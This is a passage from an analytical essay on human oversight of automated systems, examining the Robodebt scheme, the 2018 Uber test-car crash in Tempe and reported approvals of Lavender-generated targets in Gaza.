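Some officers could see that the arithmetic was wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, months before the online system started. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, quotes her complaint that the department was asking staff to "ignore evidence that no debt exists". Taylor called this a fraudulent act. She understood the evidence but didn't have the authority to act on it.

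### The online system left officers only the exceptions

The department began the Online Compliance Intervention with about 1,000 cases in July 2016 and rolled it out fully in September. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that the department was sending more than 20,000 notifications a week in the run-up to Christmas. Its officers used to investigate about that many people in a year.

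The system sent recipients a letter through myGov, the government's online portal, or to their last address on file. Some of the debts went back to 2010, so many people had moved or stopped checking their account. Recipients had 21 days to go online. If they did not, the system sent a reminder, then averaged the tax office's income figure, calculated the debt and issued a notice, all without an officer having to look at the case.

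People who did log on could also receive a debt based on averaged income. In its first letter, the department asked them to "confirm" their income, and many confirmed the yearly total because it was correct. Mr S, a casual security guard who said he had claimed benefit only when he had no work, confirmed his total in October 2016 and received a debt of A$3,777.43. The department cancelled it after he supplied more detail about his pay. Glenn concluded that the system did not make clear that it averaged income, or that averaging could be inaccurate.

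Officers dealt with the answers that the system would not accept. If someone entered earnings outside the range the system treated as reasonable, an officer reviewed the case, then either fixed the problem and returned it to the system or assessed it by hand. If the person still could not verify their figures, the tax office's figure applied. Recipients could ask for a reassessment after a debt was raised, but they had to know that something was wrong and have the records to show it.

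The department made it hard to reach an officer. The royal commission found that the department had deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters and told compliance officers to direct people online. A standard note on many recipients' records gave staff the same instruction.

### Officers returned in 2017, and averaging continued

After heavy public criticism, the department paused the system in January 2017. The new version, Employment Income Confirmation, sent a case to an officer if the recipient disputed any part of the assessment, had certain unusual kinds of income, or had neither payslips nor bank statements. The department sent the first letters by registered mail, gave people 28 days from receipt to answer, and tried to phone those who had ignored a second reminder. It also promised to pause recovery of a debt while reviewing it.

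These changes helped people who objected, but those who did not answer, or who accepted the yearly figure, could still get a debt based on averaged income. A further version, Check and Update Past Income, followed in October 2018.

| Version | Who obtained the evidence | Who calculated the debt | Who could stop a wrong debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | An officer, from the recipient and then the employer | An officer | The officer |
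| Manual programme, July 2015 | The recipient | An officer, who averaged if figures were missing | The recipient, by phoning with better figures |
| Online system, July 2016 | The recipient | Software | The recipient, online or through a reassessment; an officer in exceptional cases |
| Employment Income Confirmation, early 2017 | The recipient, with more help | Software, or an officer in disputed and complex cases | An officer, if the recipient objected |

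About four-fifths of the scheme's reviews took place after these changes, which gave officers a larger part. In its response to the royal commission, the Australian Government counts 220,439 reviews under the first online system, then 681,292 under Employment Income Confirmation and 247,459 under Check and Update Past Income. Not every review led to a debt, so the share of wrongful debts raised after the changes may differ.

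### What the Royal Commission found about automation

The commission found that the first online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). The department sent out debt notices based on wrong or wrongly applied data without anyone reviewing them. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. Removing officers was also central to the business case, because the projected savings depended on involving as few of them as possible.

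iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission called the system "extremely rigid" because its rules would stay in place until people changed them. An officer who notices that a rule gives absurd results can at least tell a supervisor, but the software repeated its mistakes. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted the same job twice if the employer's name did not match. The department had not tested the screens with users before the full launch.

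Glenn had judged the rules more favourably in 2017, finding that they captured the law accurately and could handle holiday pay, allowances and other awkward kinds of income. That may well have been true for people who entered the right amount for every fortnight, but the larger fault was in how the system treated people who had not.

The commission was especially critical of the burden on recipients. They had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know that they had been on benefits. The department left this work to recipients even though it, unlike them, had the legal power to demand payroll records. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, part of an earlier Senate inquiry, quotes a witness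 who said that the process left clients to prove their innocence. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* quotes the commission's conclusion that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

### What staff could see and change

The commission found that compliance officers, too, struggled with the online system. Staff in call centres and local offices often knew even less. Glenn found that they had too little training to explain a debt, and that some sent people who asked for help back to the online system. To deal with the extra demand, the department later hired short-term workers who lacked the necessary knowledge, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

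Ms H's complaint shows how little a human review could achieve under these conditions. In November 2016 she told the department that she had left her job in 2010, and uploaded bank statements and a contract. An officer reassessed the case and wrongly decided that she had worked all year. A debt collector then demanded the money. When she asked another officer to contact her former employer, the officer told her that this was her responsibility. The department had already phoned that employer in December 2010 and recorded the date she left, but neither officer found the record.

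Some evidence suggests that staff could not override automated steps. The Senate Community Affairs Committee reported one such case in May 2022, in a chapter that barnoldlaw's *Robodebt* (2022) reprints. An advocate from a welfare rights service described a client with an acquired brain injury who had appealed against a debt. The agency confirmed that her record was marked to pause recovery during the appeal, but she kept getting calls demanding payment. According to the advocate, Centrelink eventually said that the computer was making the calls, that staff could not override them, and that Centrelink could only reduce the amount she had to repay.

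The committee presented this as an example of staff being unable to override automated processes. It is one advocate's account of one client, and it shows how an override can fail after someone has made it: the calls continued even though a person had recorded the pause. Because the account concerns debt collection calls, it does not show that officers were unable to change how a debt was calculated. Glenn's cases show that officers could change the calculation if a recipient persisted.

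### How many people it affected

The New Daily reported that Bill Shorten, the minister responsible in 2023, put the number of victims at 433,000. Australian Greens' *Robodebt* gives 453,000 people and A$1.7 billion in claimed debts. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, fewer than the number with debts because not everyone had paid. The Senate committee received evidence of at least two suicides related to the scheme.

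The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. After refunds and other expenses, the scheme cost it a net A$565 million, according to the Greens' summary of the commission's findings.

### Why reviews and tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

Several bodies could have caught the errors that officers no longer caught. People could ask the department for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reconsidered government decisions. The Ombudsman could investigate, and government lawyers could advise that the scheme was unlawful. All of these checks operated at some point, but averaging continued until November 2019.

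Internal review corrected individual debts. Ms D, who had worked casually for three employers, received a debt of A$2,203.24 and asked for a reassessment online. By her account, she learned by text message at two o'clock the next morning that the decision stood. She handed in her payslips, and a specialist recalculated the debt at A$332.21. A review officer agreed. Neither had to decide whether averaging was lawful, because the payslips made averaging unnecessary. Reviews like this helped people who had both records and patience, but did not change the method used for everyone else.

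In 2017, the tribunal went further and found that the debts were not legally enforceable and that the department's way of calculating them was inaccurate and unreliable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read the ruling. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Her point about the volume is fair, but it does not explain why nobody had picked out a ruling that threatened the entire scheme. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the agency set up a system to bring such rulings to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first decisions in social security cases.

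### What the Ombudsman looked at

Glenn's investigation in early 2017 was the best chance to stop the scheme early. His report sets out the fortnightly test in the law and explains that tax data lacks the detail to apply it. It also describes how the department had turned averaging from a last resort into standard practice. Yet Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". A debt can be accurate in that sense even if the information is not good enough to prove it. Most of his recommendations were for clearer letters, better support and help with finding evidence.

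Glenn was reassured partly because about 20% of the people the department contacted had no debt, much the same share as under the old manual process. But in the old process, officers had gone to the employer if a recipient did not reply. The online system instead gave anyone who did not explain the discrepancy a debt based on averaged income, whether they owed anything or not. Many more debts could therefore have been wrong even though the rate was similar.

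The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office during its investigation. The royal commission had found that Wilson did not mention a 2014 legal opinion at a meeting in January 2017. When the office did receive the opinion, it came with a false explanation that the department had since changed its plans for averaging. The deception helps explain why the Ombudsman's report examined the law so little.

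That is only part of the explanation, because the report itself contains most of what was needed to raise the question. Two years later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) followed up on the recommendations and was pleased to find "significant progress". Seven months after that, the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

### Five years of legal warnings

Late in 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at DSS advised that averaging might not fit the legislation, and a policy official, David Mason, called the proposal flawed because the law required income to be assessed by the fortnight. In February 2015, the Department of Human Services told ministers that DSS thought the law had to change. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no change was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that the way the government assessed income would stay the same. According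 to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a general manager at Human Services intentionally misled DSS officers while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

Warnings continued after the launch. Karen Harfield, the general manager for customer compliance, knew by about September 2016 that averaging was affecting more recipients than intended, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt inquiry probes department role* (2022). In 2017, DSS obtained a new legal opinion supporting the scheme, but the royal commission found that it was wrong and that the lawyer had written it under pressure. That July, the barrister Peter Hanks told a conference that averaging was unlawful, and a government lawyer in the audience passed a summary to the head of the department.

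A recipient's court case forced the government to confront whether averaging could prove a debt. In March 2019, the government's own lawyers described one challenge as not "hopeless", which the royal commissioner read as a roundabout way of saying it could succeed. In September, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, wrote that averaged tax data could not by itself show that someone had been overpaid. The government announced in November that it would no longer raise debts on averaging alone. In Deanna Amato's case, the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that such calculations were not enough to establish a debt. The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

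By then, the legal objection was five years old. The later checks failed partly because officials hid the objection and partly because each body could do its own job without answering it. For example, a review officer could correct one debt and an ombudsman could improve a letter.

### Would a human in the loop have prevented it?

Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted by IDM, summed up the royal commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A good deal of evidence supports this. Officers had caught mismatched names and wrong dates before 2015, and they corrected many of the debts in Glenn's complaints after looking at real payslips. The commission itself linked the harm to the removal of people.

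But the manual programme of 2015, which had a human in the loop, already used averaging. For the person in the worked example, who is out of work, has moved house and never sees the letter, an officer following the 2015 instructions would divide A$26,000 by 26 and arrive at a debt of A$5,525, as the software did a year later. Even if the officer were careful, well trained and under no time pressure, the debt would be unlawful, because the fault was in the rule.

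The government's defence relied on a human step. Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, quotes its statement that Robodebt "did not automate debt recovery". According to the article, a Centrelink employee still endorsed the result, or should have, but averaging decided the vast majority of cases in practice. If so, the review was plainly nominal, since the employee was endorsing a number that the rules had already fixed.

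Officers could have refused, and some did object. Taylor wrote again in February 2017, this time to the head of the department, to warn that the way staff calculated debts had changed dramatically. She had said, "We should not be the ones stealing from our customers," according to the minister's opinion piece *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* (Department of Social Services). Another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, sued the government in 2026 over mistreatment she says she suffered after raising concerns. Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, reports that Blake says she opposed averaging because it was wrong. Her claims are still allegations, but Taylor's letters are on the record, and the scheme continued for more than two years after she sent them.

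Sun's summary therefore needs a condition. Officers would have prevented most of the wrongful debts if they had kept the duty to find out what people earned in each fortnight and the power to drop a case when they could not. But the department had investigated only 20,000 cases a year because finding this out was expensive, and the promised savings came largely from no longer doing it. If officers had kept that duty, Robodebt would probably have been too expensive to run at close to its actual size.

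## The Uber test car in Tempe, whose safety operator was not watching the road

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator of the Uber test car in Tempe, could overrule the software without anyone's permission, whereas officers in the Robodebt scheme needed their department's backing to drop a debt. She could take control at once by braking, steering or accelerating, or by pushing down a red knob next to the gear lever. She had an unobstructed view of the road but spent most of the last six seconds before the crash looking down.

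Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system and was testing it on an 11.2-mile loop. The system did all the driving on this route and kept going unless the safety operator, Vasquez, intervened. She had to monitor the system and the road, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency.

### The last 5.6 seconds

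Shortly before 10 pm, on a dry road with street lighting, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across North Mill Avenue, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the system classified her and what path it predicted:

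| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
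| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. The system assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system discarded its earlier positions. Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane the whole time, but the system treated her as a series of new objects, each either stationary or moving along the adjacent lane.

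The system could recognise pedestrians, but Uber had not programmed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and several told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

The system planned to steer around the object 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency but suppressed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. Vasquez started steering left 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was about a foot from Herzberg and travelling at 39 mph. It had slowed a little by then, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

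### Why the car left emergency braking to its operator

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". The system was still in development, and Uber worried that it would brake or swerve violently for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the system time to verify the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over. The worry was understandable, because Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car.

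The one-second delay applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) or a very abrupt increase in braking. After the delay, the system braked as hard as Uber allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed the car gently, and Uber relied on the operator to intervene. The car therefore responded most weakly in the most urgent emergencies, even though harder braking would have made the impact slower and less likely to kill.

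Uber's limits may have determined the outcome. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the delay began. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so if the car had braked immediately, it would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

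According to the NTSB's final report, the system alerted the operator only at the end of the one-second delay. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* instead describes the alert as coming during the delay. A press article in the AI Incident Database quotes a Tempe detective who found nothing in the system's literature about alerting operators to hazards or telling them when to take over.

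Uber therefore expected Vasquez to notice the danger herself. But the car sounded an alert when its driving system disengaged. This had happened once that night, 19 minutes before the crash, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. Such alerts may have taught operators to expect a warning whenever they needed to take control.

### How far an attentive driver needed to stop

The car was travelling at 44.3 mph, or about 65 feet per second, at first detection. At that speed it would have covered 364 feet (111 metres) in the 5.6 seconds before impact. Because it slowed a little, the NTSB puts the actual distance at about 350 feet.

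To stop, a driver first has to react and then brake. If we assume a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at the 0.92 g that police measured, or 29.6 feet per second squared, the calculation is:

- Reaction: 65 × 1.5 = 98 feet
- Braking: 65² ÷ (2 × 29.6) = 71 feet
- Total: 169 feet (52 metres)

A driver who saw Herzberg from 350 feet would have stopped with about 180 feet to spare. But the car was then at the end of a long curve and about to emerge from under an overpass. The NTSB accepts that even an attentive driver might have missed her there, because drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane. It is fairer to start where the road straightened out, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before the point of impact. From there, the outcome depends on the reaction time:

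| Reaction time | Distance needed to stop | Result from 243 feet away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 136 feet | Stops 107 feet short of Herzberg |
| 1.5 seconds | 169 feet | Stops 74 feet short |
| 2.5 seconds | 234 feet | Stops 9 feet short |
| 3.5 seconds | 299 feet | Cannot stop in time |

The driver could have taken up to about 2.6 seconds to react. The NTSB's more cautious estimate is 1.9 seconds from the end of the curve, or 3.5 seconds from the first detection. It appears to have subtracted the roughly two seconds the car takes to stop from the time left before impact. This understates the time available to react, because a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in that time at its original speed.

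The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator "would likely have had sufficient time" to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator did not need to stop completely, since slowing down would have given Herzberg more time to get out of the lane. When Vasquez looked up, about one second before impact, the car was about 60 feet from Herzberg and would have needed about 66 feet to stop, even if Vasquez had braked instantly.

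All this holds only if a driver could have seen Herzberg. She appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was much better than in the recording. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the car towards the site at 5 mph and could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. The driver knew whom to look for, so the test does not show how soon an unprepared driver would have noticed Herzberg.

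The police estimate is less convincing, at least in the version that Heavy Duty Trucking published. The police reportedly said that Vasquez could have seen Herzberg from 143 feet away and stopped about 43 feet before reaching her. That would have left her 100 feet to react and brake. Braking alone takes 71 feet, so she would have had to react in less than half a second.

### Volvo's braking system, which Uber had switched off

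The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the radars of the two systems worked on the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the car's brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could avoid her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path.

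Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at slightly over 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could avoid or mitigate a collision with a pedestrian. But some independent support comes from Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, which recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

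Volvo's system could also have helped the operator. In the simulation, it sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, when the real car was nearly 160 feet away. Vasquez would have had about 1.3 seconds to look up and start braking, whereas the alert she actually got came 0.2 seconds before impact.

By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had resolved the technical conflict by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority. It had also removed the one-second delay and programmed its own system to remember an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

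### Where the operator was looking

A camera inside the car filmed Vasquez throughout the trip. She had been on public roads for almost 39 minutes, and the car was moving for 31.5 of them. According to the NTSB, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue about 23 minutes before the crash. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, including seven times for at least three seconds.

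Police found that the safety operator looked down 204 times in 11.8 miles and was looking away for almost a third of the time the car was moving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018).

What she was looking at is less certain, because the camera did not show the bottom of the console. It did show her taking a phone out of a backpack and putting it there before the drive. Fortune (2018) reported that her Hulu account had been streaming the talent show The Voice for about 42 minutes when the crash happened. The police also noted that she sometimes seemed to smirk or laugh while looking down.

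Vasquez told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data show that she was not using it then. Marc Green reports in *Death By Uber 1* that she gave a different account, in which she was only listening to the show and was checking Slack, a messaging app, on a second phone to keep in touch with her managers.

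In both accounts, she was not watching the road. The second account fits the streaming records and the laughter, but not what she told the NTSB about where the phones were. If it is true, Uber gave its operators a reason to look at a phone while forbidding them to use one.

### One operator instead of two

When Vasquez started training in 2017, Uber put two people in each car. The one in the driver's seat watched the road, while the other monitored the system on a laptop and noted anything unusual. In the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It said that a new tablet had made note-taking simpler and that the change let it run more cars. Some employees heard that the purpose was to spread labour costs over more miles, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), but Uber denies that cost was a factor.

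The NTSB found that the change removed a safeguard and made the remaining operator's job harder. A second person could have spotted the hazard, and their presence reminded the driver to pay attention. A lone operator also had to look away from the road at least occasionally to use the tablet.

Operators told Wired that working alone for hours made it harder to resist their phones. On his first day alone in a car, Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light and reported himself. His managers showed him footage of him still typing after the car had moved off, which he did not remember, and they fired him. Flavio Beltran, who had designed Uber's poster against using phones at the wheel, lost his job for photographing a plane's trail. Both men say they would not have taken the pictures with a colleague in the car. They have an obvious reason to say so, but the NTSB's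 analysis of the second operator's role supports their claim.

Uber was also pushing to log more miles. Employees recalled managers telling them to "crush miles", and by late 2017 the programme was covering 84,000 miles a week. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said that a company would typically use a lone operator only with more mature software. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives, urging them to put the second operator back. He also complained that cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February.

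### Cameras that supervisors rarely checked

Every Uber test car had a camera pointed at the operator, so Uber could have checked whether its operators were watching the road. But supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber could not document how often they reviewed it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retraining nine and firing nine. The real number of violations was probably higher, since so little footage was checked.

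The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at footage of Vasquez before the crash. Her record was clean, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, so it was little indication of whether she watched the road. A supervisor told Wired that Uber did not monitor operators live because it did not want them to feel spied on.

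Uber had few other protections against automation complacency. It told operators to keep their hands and feet hovering over the controls, partly to keep them alert. According to the Phoenix New Times, Vasquez told police that she had been driving without her hands on the wheel or her feet on the pedals. They may have been hovering as instructed, but her statement does not establish that. Operators could drive for four and a half hours before a required break. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in that field.

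The problem was well known in the industry. According to Wired, Google had employees test self-driving cars on their commutes in 2013 and told them to watch the road. Some typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes or slept on the motorway. Google ended the experiment within weeks and decided to aim for cars that did not depend on a human.

In March 2018, Vasquez was driving the loop in autonomous mode for the 73rd time. The NTSB considered her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. *Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sumwalt, 2019), the board chairman's testimony to the US Senate, applied the same point to drivers of ordinary cars with partial automation, who often stop paying attention while the car steers itself.

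### The board's probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against their automation complacency. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It found that Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

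The board adopted the probable cause by three votes to none. But at the same meeting Sumwalt called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe*. Vice-chairman Bruce Landsberg added a statement saying that Uber's management had also been complacent. He thought Uber had removed the second person because everything was going so well, much as an operator stops watching a car that drives well.

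### Whether the board named the wrong cause

In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, agrees with nearly all of the NTSB's analysis but calls its conclusion astonishing. He points out that the board itself describes people as very poor at monitoring reliable automation. Uber gave Vasquez that task and then removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. The company had months to design a safer test, far longer than the few seconds she had to react.

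Green suspects that the NTSB treats the last event before a crash as its probable cause and everything earlier as a contributing factor. If so, the board applied the rule inconsistently. Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure to predict her path also came in the final seconds, but the board listed the first as a contributing factor and the second as neither. The criticism is fair even though the board's detailed findings cover the software's limits, because many people read only the probable cause. The board does not assign blame, but most readers would take "probable cause" to mean blame.

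Green goes further and argues that Vasquez's looking away did not change the outcome, because very few people supervising such a car would have avoided Herzberg, who was wearing dark clothes and crossing where drivers did not expect anyone. In *Death By Uber 3*, Green objects that the police relied solely on data about drivers of conventional cars, who react faster than people supervising automation. Some research suggests that these supervisors need up to seven seconds to take over.

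The objection to the police method is sound, and the table above shows how much the result depends on the reaction time. At 3.5 seconds, a driver starting from the end of the curve could not have stopped. But Uber required its operators to watch the road with a foot over the brake, and an operator doing so should react faster than someone interrupted by an alert during another task. An attentive operator might not have saved Herzberg, but one who was looking down had almost no chance of doing so.

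Those who hold Vasquez responsible reply that she broke a clear rule. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, taught the ban in the first week of training and could fire people for a single violation. ABC10 reported that the police blamed her inattention and her "disregard for her assigned job function". Prosecutors later charged her but not Uber. Even some colleagues who had lapsed themselves saw her conduct as different from their own. When Wired asked Beltran whether his photo was only slightly less serious than what Vasquez had done, he rejected the comparison.

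The timing supports this reply. Vasquez's account started streaming the show at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Complacency explains why a person's mind wanders after many uneventful miles, but she started the show before that night's drive could have become monotonous, whether she meant to watch it or only to listen. The 72 earlier loops may still have persuaded her that this was safe. The NTSB itself described her 26.5-second look as deliberate.

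Vasquez probably broke the rule knowingly, but the rule was still not an adequate safeguard. Uber knew that operators were breaking it and had already fired nine of them, yet it rarely checked the footage. When it resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. On the night of the crash, such a system would have detected Vasquez's longest look away from the road about 23 minutes before the car reached Herzberg.

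## Reported approvals of computer-generated targets in Gaza within seconds

Israeli intelligence officers said that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza they approved one person after another as a target for bombing. One of them said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and handled dozens a day.

Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who writes for +972 Magazine and Local Call, published the account in *‘Lavender’* in April 2024 (Abraham 2024). He had interviewed six officers who had served in the war and had used AI to find people to kill. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of it. They repeated and expanded their denial in autumn 2026, after Abraham co-directed a film on the same subject.

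### Why the army wanted more targets

In earlier wars, the army reserved the term "human target" for senior militants whom it was prepared to bomb at home, even if civilians were present. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find out where he lived and when he was there. The list contained a few dozen names, so staff could manage it by hand.

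Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023. According to Abraham's sources, the army then decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever their rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, and Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked the junior members.

The commander of Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, had proposed a "target machine" in a book published under a pen name in 2021. He described people as a bottleneck in both finding and approving targets, but wrote that people would still decide whether to attack. If a machine produces more targets for the same number of officers, each officer has less time for each decision.

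### How Lavender scored people

Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. According to Abraham's sources, it rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The rating was a risk score, like the one in the Dutch benefits model.

The software learned what known militants had in common and looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. The 2021 book suggests characteristics that such a machine could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones often and changing addresses often. The last two are poor evidence in wartime, because people who flee bombing also move and lose or share their phones.

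The training examples may also have caused errors, as in the Dutch model. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. The software would then give higher ratings to other people who communicated as civil defence workers do.

People became potential targets only if their rating was above a threshold, which the army could change. B., a senior officer, said that on days when nobody's rating was high enough, the army attacked people with lower ratings. At times the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, and the system then picked out police officers and civil defence staff.

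Lavender marked people, and another Israeli system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), picks out buildings. A former intelligence officer called Habsora "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation.

### What the officers checked

The army first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it had identified Hamas affiliation correctly about 90% of the time. After that, Abraham's sources said, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. The officers were essentially to treat its choice as an order.

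For suspected junior militants, the officer's one remaining check was to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he could tell by listening to the person's voice, and that he had "zero added value as a human". If the target was a man, the army could bomb him once someone had examined the likely harm to civilians.

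*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that such hurried checks probably came from a mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. The officers' account points mainly to the pressure and to a deliberate policy. They knew the error rate, and one said it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and that he was willing to accept the mistakes. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and he also trusted the software more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

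Automation bias may still have influenced the decision to rely on Lavender. But while better training might help an officer who has the evidence open and defers to the machine, an officer who has been told to skip the evidence needs a different instruction.

### 37,000 checks and 3,700 errors

Two simple calculations show what the officers' figures would imply if every one of the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked had gone through B.'s check:

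- Time: 37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours
- People wrongly marked: 37,000 × 10% = 3,700

At 20 seconds per person, checking all 37,000 people on the list would take about 206 hours, which ten officers could do in less than three eight-hour shifts each. Spending an hour on each person would take 37,000 hours, or about 46 days for 100 analysts working eight hours a day. That is a lot of work for an army at war, but it looks possible. B.'s figures also suggest that the 20 seconds were a choice. Sixty such checks take 20 minutes, so they can't have filled his day, although he presumably had other duties.

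The figure of 3,700 is a rough estimate. If the staff checked 300 people, for instance, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, which would put the number of errors between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. The error rate can also change with the threshold. Suppose 10% of the 20,000 people with the highest ratings were misidentified, and a lower threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 20% were misidentified. The longer list would then contain 5,400 errors, or almost 15%. A sample taken before the army lowered the threshold would not have measured this increase.

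It is also unclear what counted as an error. The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, and one source asked whether that included someone who had left the group or helped it without a salary. Such a person could count as affiliated without being a fighter.

### People marked and people struck

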